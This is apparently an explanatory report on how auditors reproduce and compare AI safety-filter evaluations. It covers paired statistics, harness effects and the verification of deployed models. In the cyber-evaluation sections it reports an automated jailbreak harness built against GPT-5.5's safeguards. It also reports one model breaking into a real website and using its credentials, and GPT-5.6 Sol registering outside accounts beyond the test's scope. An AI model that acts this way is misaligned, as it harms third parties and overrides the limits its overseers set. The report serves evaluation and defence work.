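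Comparing the runs item by item turns the same gap between the totals from a borderline result into a fairly clear one, with no extra requests. The test for separate samples allows for one run having drawn harder requests than the other, which accounts for much of its standard error of 0.72 points. That could not have happened here, because both runs used the same requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working from the item-by-item differences for this reason. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for the standard error, which divides the variance of those differences by the number of items and takes the square root. For the filter, the result is 0.47 points. The 95% interval for the rise in the miss rate is then about 0.5 to 2.3 points, compared with just below zero to 2.8 under the separate-samples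 method.

Pairing helps only to the extent that the same requests tend to get through each time. If the 20 misses and the 34 misses had been entirely different requests, the coin-toss test would have given a p-value of about 0.08. Pairing also requires the vendor to hand over results for each request, since nobody can reconstruct the pairs from totals.

A p-value of 0.004 doesn't identify what changed. It is also valid only if the 22 flips were independent, and requests sent on the same afternoon share a server and its load, which might push all the borderline ones in the same direction. The auditor can check for this by comparing the system with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes this check as a "null test" on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is known to be zero. If the flips between two of the auditor's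 own runs, made on different days with nothing altered, also split 18 to 4, the split is not evidence against the vendor's figure.

A high p-value doesn't establish agreement. The sensitivity setting had changed in the earlier re-run, where 12 requests went from block to miss and five went the other way. Yet the exact test on those flips gives a p-value of about 0.14, which most people would report as "no significant difference".

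### When nothing gets through

For the most dangerous requests, a vendor will want to report no misses. If the test finds none, the simple formula for the standard error gives zero, which is absurd, because a test without misses doesn't prove that the filter never fails.

A better way to bound the filter's failure rate is to find the highest rate at which it would still have at least a 5% chance of passing every trial. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of passing all n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for all but small tests.

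With 59 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is just below 5%. With 1,000, it is just below 0.3%, which is still compatible with almost 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. A tester would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million. If one failure is allowed, showing a rate below 5% takes 93 trials instead of 59.

Comparing two runs has little power to detect a difference when misses are rare. A filter that lets through one request in 1,000 has a 37% chance of blocking every request in a test of 1,000, so the vendor and the auditor could plausibly both report perfect scores. If the vendor reports no misses and the auditor finds five among the same requests, a paired test gives a p-value of 0.06, and it takes six misses to fall below 0.05. But if the vendor claims that nothing gets through, a single miss that recurs when the request is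 re-sent is enough to disprove the claim.

The bound holds only if future requests come from the same population as the test requests. A test of plainly worded English questions doesn't bound the failure rate for requests in Swahili, or for requests from an attacker who keeps only the wordings that get past the filter. Sending the same 1,000 requests again doesn't lower the bound to 3/2,000, because the auditor learns more only about how the filter treats those requests.

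The requests also have to be independent, and test sets often aren't. A vendor in a hurry might write 100 harmful requests and have a model reword each of them nine times. If the filter recognises one version it will probably recognise the other nine, so 1,000 blocks are worth fewer than 1,000 independent trials. A common approximation for groups of equal size is

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

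where m is the number of versions in each group and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ten versions and ρ at 0.5, the 1,000 requests count as about 182. The upper bound for a clean test rises from 0.3% to 1.6%. If ρ is 1, only the 100 original requests count and the bound is about 3%. A clean test contains no failures from which to estimate ρ, so a cautious auditor counts the originals.

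Grouping widens ordinary error bars too. With ρ at 0.5, the standard error on the vendor's 2% would rise from 0.44 percentage points to about 1.0. When there are some failures, testers can estimate the effect from the data. Miller's clustered formula adds a term for each pair of items in the same group, so groups whose items fail together raise the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* estimates the effect by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

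### Three rounds of joint testing by governments

An international network of government AI institutes held three rounds of tests in 2024 and 2025 to find out how far competent testers agree when they test the same model. The network wanted to improve methods, so it was mainly interested in the differences between teams.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first round in October and November 2024, on the open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, all three tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after showing it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

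The teams shared code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that the gap came from limits on answer length and from how each team's software extracted the final answer, not from the model's mathematics. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the American team and 94.8% for the British.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes the corrected results as aligned. Whether they agree depends on the rule used to compare them. The American and British scores have margins of ±0.5 and ±0.6, each equal to one standard error on the benchmark's 1,319 test questions. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 1.6-point gap between them is about two standard errors of the difference, with a p-value of about 0.04. All three teams asked the same questions, so a paired comparison could have given a more precise answer.

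The same three teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore gave four examples and scored 77.5. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent time refining detailed instructions, and scored 82.7. The margins of error that teams reported were only 0.3 and 0.4 points, so chance does not explain the nine-point gap. Those margins describe the uncertainty within each team's set-up, and a reader who took them for uncertainty about the model would have been badly misled.

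In the second round of joint testing, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* dates to February 2025, Singapore tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin Chinese sets, using the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups to isolate the effect of that difference. Singapore repeated its English run twice and its Japanese run once. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) call those repeats "sufficiently consistent", but their account of the method gives no threshold. The main analysis then used a single run per language.

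The third round moved on to testing agents, and the network published its results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia divided the cybersecurity part, which included the 79 puzzles. They began with a shared baseline to make sure their set-ups matched: temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same two tools. Then each institute varied one thing at a time.

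Most of the variations made little difference overall. Higher temperatures reduced the performance of one of the two models, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which, naming Model E in the results and Model F in the closing recommendations. Their conclusion about prompts depends on how they analyse the data. In one part of the report, they describe Model F's fall from 56.5% to 50.8% on the puzzles, after a change of prompt, as reduced performance. In another, they pool both models and two sets of tasks in one statistical model and find no significant effect from the prompt. Uncertainty about success rates shrank over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off, so running ten added little.

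There seems to have been no fourth round. The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, reports written guidance and plans for more. Under the guidance, outside evaluators should make results comparable in both how they generate outputs and how they score them, the two steps at which the mathematics scores diverged in 2024. The guidance is less useful to an auditor of safety controls, because the tests that NAAIMES (2026) covers mostly measure what a model can do.

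All three rounds had advantages that an auditor of a commercial filter will often lack. Most of the models in the joint runs were open-weight, so the teams could usually use the same model files. The teams also wanted to understand why their results differed, and they could read each other's code. None of them was checking a figure that a company had an interest in defending. Even so, a gap of over five points remained until they compared logs.

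### Setting the tolerance before the re-run

The auditor and the buyer have to set the tolerance before either sees the new result, for the same reason that they settle ambiguous outcomes in advance. The first round of joint testing led the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to discuss a formal version of this, in which testers register their methods before starting.

It is sensible to base the tolerance for disagreement on the buyer's decision. Suppose the buyer would choose the same filter whether it missed 2% or 3% of harmful requests, but would reconsider if it missed more. The tolerance is then one percentage point. Under a standard equivalence test, the auditor declares a match only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the paired difference lies between −1 and +1 percentage points. (The interval is 90% because the rule combines two one-sided tests at 5% each.) A match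 then requires evidence that the results agree, as it should. If the auditor instead declared a match whenever there was no significant difference, the easiest way to get one would be to run a test too small to detect a difference.

For the filter, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 2.2 points, so the auditor can't declare a match or say that the miss rate has risen by more than a point. The data support the conclusion that the filter did worse in the re-run, by an amount that may or may not matter to the buyer. With a tolerance of three points, the same data would have been a match despite the p-value of 0.004, so anyone allowed to choose the tolerance after seeing the results could have reached either verdict.

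The auditor should also check beforehand that an honest vendor would be likely to pass, using the null test to measure how many outcomes flip when nothing has changed. If 22 in 1,000 flip, the two totals must be within two misses of each other to meet the one-point rule, and an unchanged filter would pass slightly less than half the time. With 4,000 requests in each run and the same share of flips, it would pass about 99% of the time. If nobody will pay for 4,000 requests, the parties should know before they start that they have to accept a wider tolerance or a good chance of an inconclusive result.

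Audits that repeat many tests also need a rule for handling false alarms. If the auditor re-runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged system and flags every p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The auditor can set a stricter threshold, or re-run the items whose results changed before treating a flag as a finding.

These calculations work only if the conditions are the same in both runs. OpenAI advises evaluators who compare systems to keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and to use either a shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. When METR changed the software and tasks behind its own evaluations, it retested models under the new set-up because the change itself could have affected the scores.

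If the two results match within the stated tolerance, the auditor can say that the vendor's figure is repeatable to within that margin for these requests and this configuration. The match doesn't show that the figure is right, because two runs with the same faulty grader will also match closely.

A mismatch is a reason to look for a cause, and auditors have to check their own work too. In the 2024 mathematics test, the score that was furthest out also changed the most when the teams fixed their code. For the filter, the quickest check is to re-send the 22 changed requests many times, as in the earlier re-run, to separate the borderline ones from any that now get through every time. If nobody finds the cause, the auditor should report both results. Averaging them into a miss rate of 2.7% would hide from the buyer that the filter's performance depends on something no one has identified.

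## What a result says about other configurations and later versions

If the auditor's re-run matches the vendor's figure within the agreed tolerance, both results still describe only the configuration tested, meaning the exact system and test conditions. The buyer's assistant will differ from that configuration in some ways, and the vendor will probably replace this version of the filter within months. How far the figure still applies depends on which differences change the filter's performance, and an auditor can rarely tell which ones do without measuring.

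### What makes up a configuration

A model's name identifies only part of a tested system. In its 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report the model, its reasoning setting (how much it may think before answering), the tools it can use, the safeguards around it, and the harness (the software that gives the model its task and manages its memory, tools and retries). It also asks for the budget, including tokens, attempts, time and cost. An auditor testing a filter would also report its sensitivity, the languages and file types it reads, and the model it runs on.

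In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI reasoning, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness treats every developer's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

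The two best scores also came from different reasoning settings, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses row by row.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At max reasoning, changing the harness raised the score by 35.9 points. The parts of a configuration also interact. Going from low to max reasoning added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter, so an auditor who measured the effect of reasoning in one harness would have badly mispredicted it in the other. More reasoning didn't always help, as the model scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little.

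OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official harness, and 38.3% after staff turned on two settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

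ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Both are valid for their purpose, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, describes how news reports compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison as those reports in its own launch coverage.

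The token budget can also greatly affect a result. When UK AISI let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million to attack simulated computer networks, performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI wants evaluators to report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget tested.

For a filter, the equivalent is the number of attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has a 2% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The vendor's 98% figure covers one attempt per request, but an attacker who tries 50 rewordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

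Attackers can build harnesses as well. UK AISI's testers found an attack on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had provided. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that inserted the attack into each conversation and kept applying it after a block. A test using only hand-typed prompts would have supported a narrower claim about those safeguards.

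### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, it claimed a score of over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch ran its own test of the released model and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Crouse, in *OpenAI's o3*, dates Epoch's results to 18 April 2025.

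Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, and might also have tested on an older set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used a newer set of 290. If the two sets were separate samples, the gap between their scores would be about four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. ARC Prize, which had tested a pre-release version of o3, said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the production model was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model also did significantly worse than the December preview on ARC Prize's own tests, which fits this explanation.

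All of these explanations are plausible, and none requires anyone to have invented a figure. But nobody can divide the 15-point difference among them, because the model version, the computing budget and the problems may all have changed together. To separate their effects, someone would have to run the December model on Epoch's problems with Epoch's budget. The lower figure was more useful to customers because it came from the model they could use.

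Test sets also have versions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set. A model's score could change between the two versions even if the model stayed the same. The filter's score could also change if its vendor revised the 1,000 requests between tests.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Some testers leave out the safety controls on purpose, because they learn little about how much a model could help a hacker if it refuses to answer. The developer may give them a version that refuses less, or switch off the classifiers that look for dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) explains that such tests measure underlying capability, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments".

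If the auditor switched off the vendor's filter and sent the model the 1,000 harmful requests, the result would indicate how much harm the model could do if the filter failed. That would help the buyer decide how good the filter needs to be, but it wouldn't estimate the filter's block rate.

If skilled testers with a generous budget can't get a model to do something dangerous with its safeguards off, the same model with safeguards on and the same tools probably can't do it either. If they succeed, the deployed product may still be safe or unsafe, depending on its safeguards. To find out, an auditor has to test the product with the safeguards on, at the settings customers get.

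Comparisons between versions are harder to interpret when the safeguards may differ. OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the targets it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and that Astra did so in 0% of cases. The comparison leaves unclear whether Astra also ran without them. If it did, the improvement came from the model; otherwise, some of it may have come from the safeguards. Customers use GPT-5.6 Sol with production safeguards, so the 48% isn't an estimate of how often it goes beyond permitted targets when they use it.

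### Conditions that the testers did not intend

The actual configuration of a test can differ from the one the testers describe, even when they describe it honestly. In one example from OpenAI's account of the outside cyber evaluations, the security-testing company Irregular had OpenAI's models search for hidden information by breaking into a simulated target. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the environment connected. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and one of the models broke into that website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. It also found and used credentials for operating the site.

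A report written before anyone noticed the mistake would have listed "no internet access" as part of the configuration. Another tester who followed that report would have run a different test and might have gotten a different score, because a model with internet access can download tools or look up answers.

In UK AISI's test, the network settings were as the testers intended, but nothing in the instructions or the set-up kept the agents within the intended boundary. UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so that the agents could find tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but did not cover what the agents could do on the open internet. UK AISI found 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another laboratory went beyond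 the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things registered accounts with outside companies. UK AISI considered these actions unsanctioned and said the gap in the instructions may have contributed to them.

The evaluation began on 25 July, and UK AISI's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. OpenAI's account of both cases depends on what the testers told it, and Irregular had not finished its investigation when OpenAI published.

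An isolated test environment is a safety control, so an auditor should test it before relying on it. A simple test is to try to reach a harmless outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. The auditor can also check the network logs after the run. The filter can be tested in a similar way. Before sending the 1,000 requests, the auditor can send one and read in the live log which version and sensitivity handled it. If the vendor's testers had done this, they would have seen that the sensitivity was one step above the default.

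### Is the tested system the one that customers use?

The buyer also needs to know that the live filter is the one the auditor tested. The vendor may have given the auditor a separate endpoint (a network address through which software reaches the service) and may run a different filter for customers. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the live servers run an older version or a copy that the vendor has compressed to save money.

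Auditors have several ways to compare a tested system with a live one.

| Method | What a match supports | What it costs or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Version records and file hashes | The live files are the ones the auditor tested | Little computing, but access to the live servers or trust in the vendor's records |
| Comparing answers from two endpoints | The two systems behave alike on the requests sent | Many requests and a trusted copy for reference |
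| Comparing token probabilities | The same model probably produced both sets of answers | A reference copy, and a provider that discloses the probabilities |
| Secure hardware | The chip loaded the stated code and weights | Special chips, some lost speed, the vendor's co-operation |
| Cryptographic proof | The stated model computed this particular answer | A great deal of extra computing for large models |

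A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing the file produces a different string. If the auditor records the hash of the tested filter and later gets the same hash from the filter on the live server, the two files are identical. The sensitivity setting, the instructions and the rules that route requests may be in other files, so the auditor has to hash those too.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the server, so they compare answers. Providers have a financial motive to swap in a cheaper model, and Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether a customer could detect the swap. Their hardest case was quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. Earlier researchers had used a trained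 classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but it did no better than chance at telling models from their quantised copies. Asking a model to identify itself can reveal its family, such as Llama, but not its size or precision, and the provider can instruct it to give another name.

Auditors cannot check whether a service is running a particular model by requiring its answers to be identical to those of a local copy. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with the software set to always pick the most probable token. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly.

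A statistical test allows for this variation. The one that Cai and colleagues used, from earlier work by Gao and colleagues, computes

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are answers from one endpoint, y and y′ are answers from the other, E is the average, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both endpoints run the same system, answers from different endpoints are as alike as answers from the same one, and the result is close to zero. To find out whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a value at least as large as the real one.

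With smaller models, this test detected a quantised copy less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger models, but only if the provider used the copy for most requests. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test did no better than chance. It can also wrongly flag an honest provider. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that such tests compare a service with one reference configuration, so a legitimate change in how a provider runs a model looks like a substitution. This matters less to an auditor of a safety control than to someone who wants to accuse a provider of cheating, because any change in behaviour may affect the block rate, whatever the provider's motive.

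Token probabilities give a stronger signal than text because even small changes to a model's weights alter them. But they also vary slightly with the chips and software, and a customer needs a trusted copy of the model to compare against. Outsiders don't have such a copy of a closed model. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not disclose any token probabilities. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that outside auditors typically see only a fixed user interface and have no control over sampling or internal logs.

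A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors can make this harder by writing new questions and sending them from ordinary customer accounts.

A filter is easier to compare than a chatbot because it gives one decision per request. The auditor can send the same 300 requests to the test endpoint and the live one. If all 300 decisions match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the two filters disagree on no more than about 1% of such requests, as long as repeated requests to the same filter get the same decision. The check is more sensitive if it includes many borderline requests, because almost any filter will block the obvious ones. It could still miss a change that affects only a rare kind of request.

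#### Moonshot's checks of other companies

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can sell access to them. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* checks how well those companies serve the models. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tool sends a fixed set of prompts to a company's endpoint and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It focuses on tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to trigger actions in other software. It measures whether the company's endpoint returns tool calls for the same prompts as Moonshot's service does, and whether those calls have the required format.

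In results from 15 November 2025, Moonshot's main service made 1,958 tool calls, its faster version made 1,984, and Fireworks, an outside company, made 1,703. Fireworks made 13% fewer calls than Moonshot's main service, while Moonshot's own two services differed by about 1%. Every call had the right format, so a check of format alone would have found no difference between the three services. Moonshot's threshold for similarity is 73%, which leaves room for sizeable differences.

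Comparing behaviour can also reveal faults that comparing weights would miss. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, Moonshot's service produced 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 responses with no format errors, but when a developer ran the published K2 model in vLLM, a program for serving models, the first results were "broken". A hash of the weights would not have revealed the fault, because it came from running the model in different software.

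Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes further tests, including long mathematical answers that expose quantisation errors short tests miss. Moonshot also gives companies early access to models so that they can check their systems before release, and it plans to maintain a public ranking. Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it has an interest in the outcome. The companies under test also have access to the prompts, so passing is weaker evidence if a company wants to cheat than if it wants to find its own mistakes.

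#### Proof from hardware or mathematics

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that protects the software inside it from the machine's operator. The chip can issue a signed record of the code and weights it has loaded, which the auditor compares with the system they tested. The auditor no longer has to trust the vendor about what is running, but does have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

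Cai and colleagues measured how much the system slowed a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. With 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use, it fell by 3%, although the wait for the first token grew by 16%. The bigger obstacle is that the provider has to install the system and publish enough about its software for outsiders to know which record to expect.

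With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider would give mathematical evidence that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. Cai and colleagues did not test this method, and they note that it has substantial overhead for large models.

These methods can connect a test result to the live filter, but they provide no evidence that the test was any good.

### Carrying a result forward

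Financial auditors often face the same problem with automated controls, such as a program that calculates interest. In *AS 2201*, the PCAOB allows them to rely on an earlier test without repeating it, because fully automated controls don't generally break down through human failure. It calls this benchmarking. The auditor has to verify that the control hasn't changed since the earlier test, known as the baseline. The company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations must also be effective and continue to be tested. The auditor has to consider the data the program uses as well, since an interest calculation depends on its table of rates.

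The PCAOB sets no fixed period for how long a baseline lasts, but Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, writes that auditors generally consider three years appropriate, or less if the configuration changes significantly.

The rule depends on several assumptions, all of which are less secure for a filter built on a trained model. One test can settle how an unchanged interest program handles a given input, because the program gives the same answer every time. A filter may answer the same borderline request differently from one run to the next, even if nothing in it has changed. The auditor can manage this by carrying forward a block rate with its margin of error.

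Showing that nothing has changed is harder. The PCAOB mentions a reliable report of compilation dates as possible evidence, because programmers must recompile a program after changing its code. But an engineer can change a filter's sensitivity, instructions or weights without compiling anything. The PCAOB also says that benchmarking works especially well for purchased software whose vendor doesn't allow customers to modify the code. A filter on the vendor's servers seems to fit that description, but the vendor can change it without telling the buyer.

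The PCAOB considers stable programs better suited to benchmarking, and AI vendors update theirs often. Suppose a vendor updates its filter every month, and each update has a 5% chance of lowering the block rate enough to matter to the buyer. The chance that at least one update has done so is 46% after a year and 84% after three years. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, a three-year-old baseline would be worth very little.

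The most damaging failure occurs when the inputs change. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that works only if all the amounts in a file are positive. An accounting program may never receive a negative amount, but people search for inputs that a filter handles badly and tell others what they find. An unchanged filter can therefore block a smaller share of harmful requests than it did six months ago. Proof that the program is unchanged lets the auditor carry forward the result for the vendor's 1,000 requests, but not the claim that the filter blocks 98% of the harmful requests people now send.

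The PCAOB has related rules for companies that depend on an outside service, and they suit a buyer who receives an audit report the vendor commissioned earlier. Under these rules, the auditor asks what has changed since the tests and gathers more evidence the older the tests and the more significant the changes. Some reports also reach conclusions that hold only if the customer takes certain measures. If the vendor's auditor assumed that every uploaded document would pass through the filter, the conclusion does not cover an assistant that sends documents straight to the model.

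Reviews of a developer's internal controls go out of date in the same way. In a 2026 pilot, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, assessed OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood up to 21 July. The news outlet CNA reported that they had not verified the later fixes.

### When to test again

The buyer can follow the useful part of the accountants' rule by setting a baseline, checking for changes and renewing the baseline when there is reason to doubt it. For a filter, those reasons should include events outside the program as well as changes to it.

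| Trigger | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the filter's weights, instructions or sensitivity | Run the original requests and fresh ones, and compare the old and new versions item by item |
| The buyer changes the model behind the filter, or gives it new tools | Test the whole assistant, because the same miss may now do more harm |
| The assistant starts to accept a new language or file type, or users get a new route to it | Write and send harmful requests of the new kind |
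| Someone publishes or uses a way around the filter | Test that attack and variations on it, even if the filter hasn't changed |
| A regular check of the live filter gives unexpected results | Stop relying on the baseline until somebody finds the cause |
| The vendor cannot show what has changed | Treat the filter as a new version |
| The baseline reaches its agreed maximum age | Repeat the test with new requests and current attacks |

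For the regular check, the buyer could send the 300 comparison requests to the live filter every day and look for decisions that differ from the baseline. Some decisions will change by chance, so the auditor should run a null test first. The requests should arrive the way customers' requests do, or the check may cover a route that customers don't use. This check can detect an unannounced update, but because the requests stay the same, it can't detect new attacks.

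The maximum age of a test result should depend on how much harm a failure would cause. The PCAOB lists the consequences of errors among the factors that determine when to renew a baseline, and Protiviti notes that auditors typically don't use benchmarking in high-risk areas such as revenue. By the same reasoning, a buyer might accept a year-old result for a spam filter but want a new test of a weapons filter before every update goes live. The vendor would then have to announce updates in advance and keep the old version running long enough for the auditor to compare it with the new one.

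Re-testing only the part that changed takes less work and is often reasonable. If the vendor corrects a spelling mistake in a warning message, there is no need to hire attackers again. But the parts of a configuration can interact, as they did in ARC Prize's tests of Astra, where the effect of the reasoning setting depended almost entirely on the harness. The auditor should therefore also run at least a small test of the whole assistant after any change that could affect the filter's decisions.

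## Flaws that a re-run repeats

An auditor can test the right version of the filter and reproduce the vendor's block rate within the agreed tolerance, even when that rate doesn't support the claim the vendor bases on it. A re-run uses the same requests as the vendor's test, usually the same rule for what counts as a block, and always the same assumption that the filter treats test requests the way it treats ordinary users' requests. If any of these is wrong, both runs are wrong in the same direction.

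### Broken test items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers long used to compare models. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model reads the report and the code and writes a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, with three experts checking each one.

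OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. It had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. The engineers found material flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

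In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For one of these problems, the programmers had fixed three bugs at once, but the model's instructions covered only one.

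If a test requires a particular function name, a correct fix that uses a different name will fail no matter how often someone runs the test. Repeating it over 64 attempts only makes it look more certain that the model can't do the work.

The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 benchmark tasks it covered, or 59.4%. The Decoder reported that figure as a minimum for the whole benchmark, but OpenAI chose the 138 because models often failed them, and faulty tests should be most common among such tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

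Choosing failed tasks also meant that the engineers would mostly find flaws that lower scores. OpenAI separately looked for contamination, which raises scores because the model has seen the problem or its answer in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem texts. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem did not, and that it apparently knew from the software's release notes. Re-running the benchmark would repeat both the errors that lower scores and those that raise them.

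OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

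The best model had scored 80.3% on those tasks, which should be impossible if 30% of them can't be solved. Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy. The engineers found that 9.4% of all tasks were flawed mainly because their tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Even excluding these, about a quarter of the benchmark would be unfair to a model that did exactly what the instructions asked, so such a model could score at most about 75%. Models must therefore be passing some unfair tasks too, either by guessing the missing requirement or by remembering the original fix.

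The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole set by someone outside OpenAI, which found a similar share of the tasks unsolvable, 15% to 24%. Outside support is useful here because OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks stay in use. In discussing the earlier audit, The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are.

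Both benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how well a safety control works, but a filter's test set can have the same kinds of flaws. An auditor will naturally read the 20 misses, some of which may be harmless requests that the vendor's staff mislabelled. In that case, the filter is better than its score. The auditor also needs to read a sample of the 980 blocks, because any mistakes that inflate the score will be there. If many of the blocked requests are so crude that no real attacker would send them, the 98% is correct but is very poor evidence of how well the filter stops real attacks.

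### Scorers that accept shortcuts

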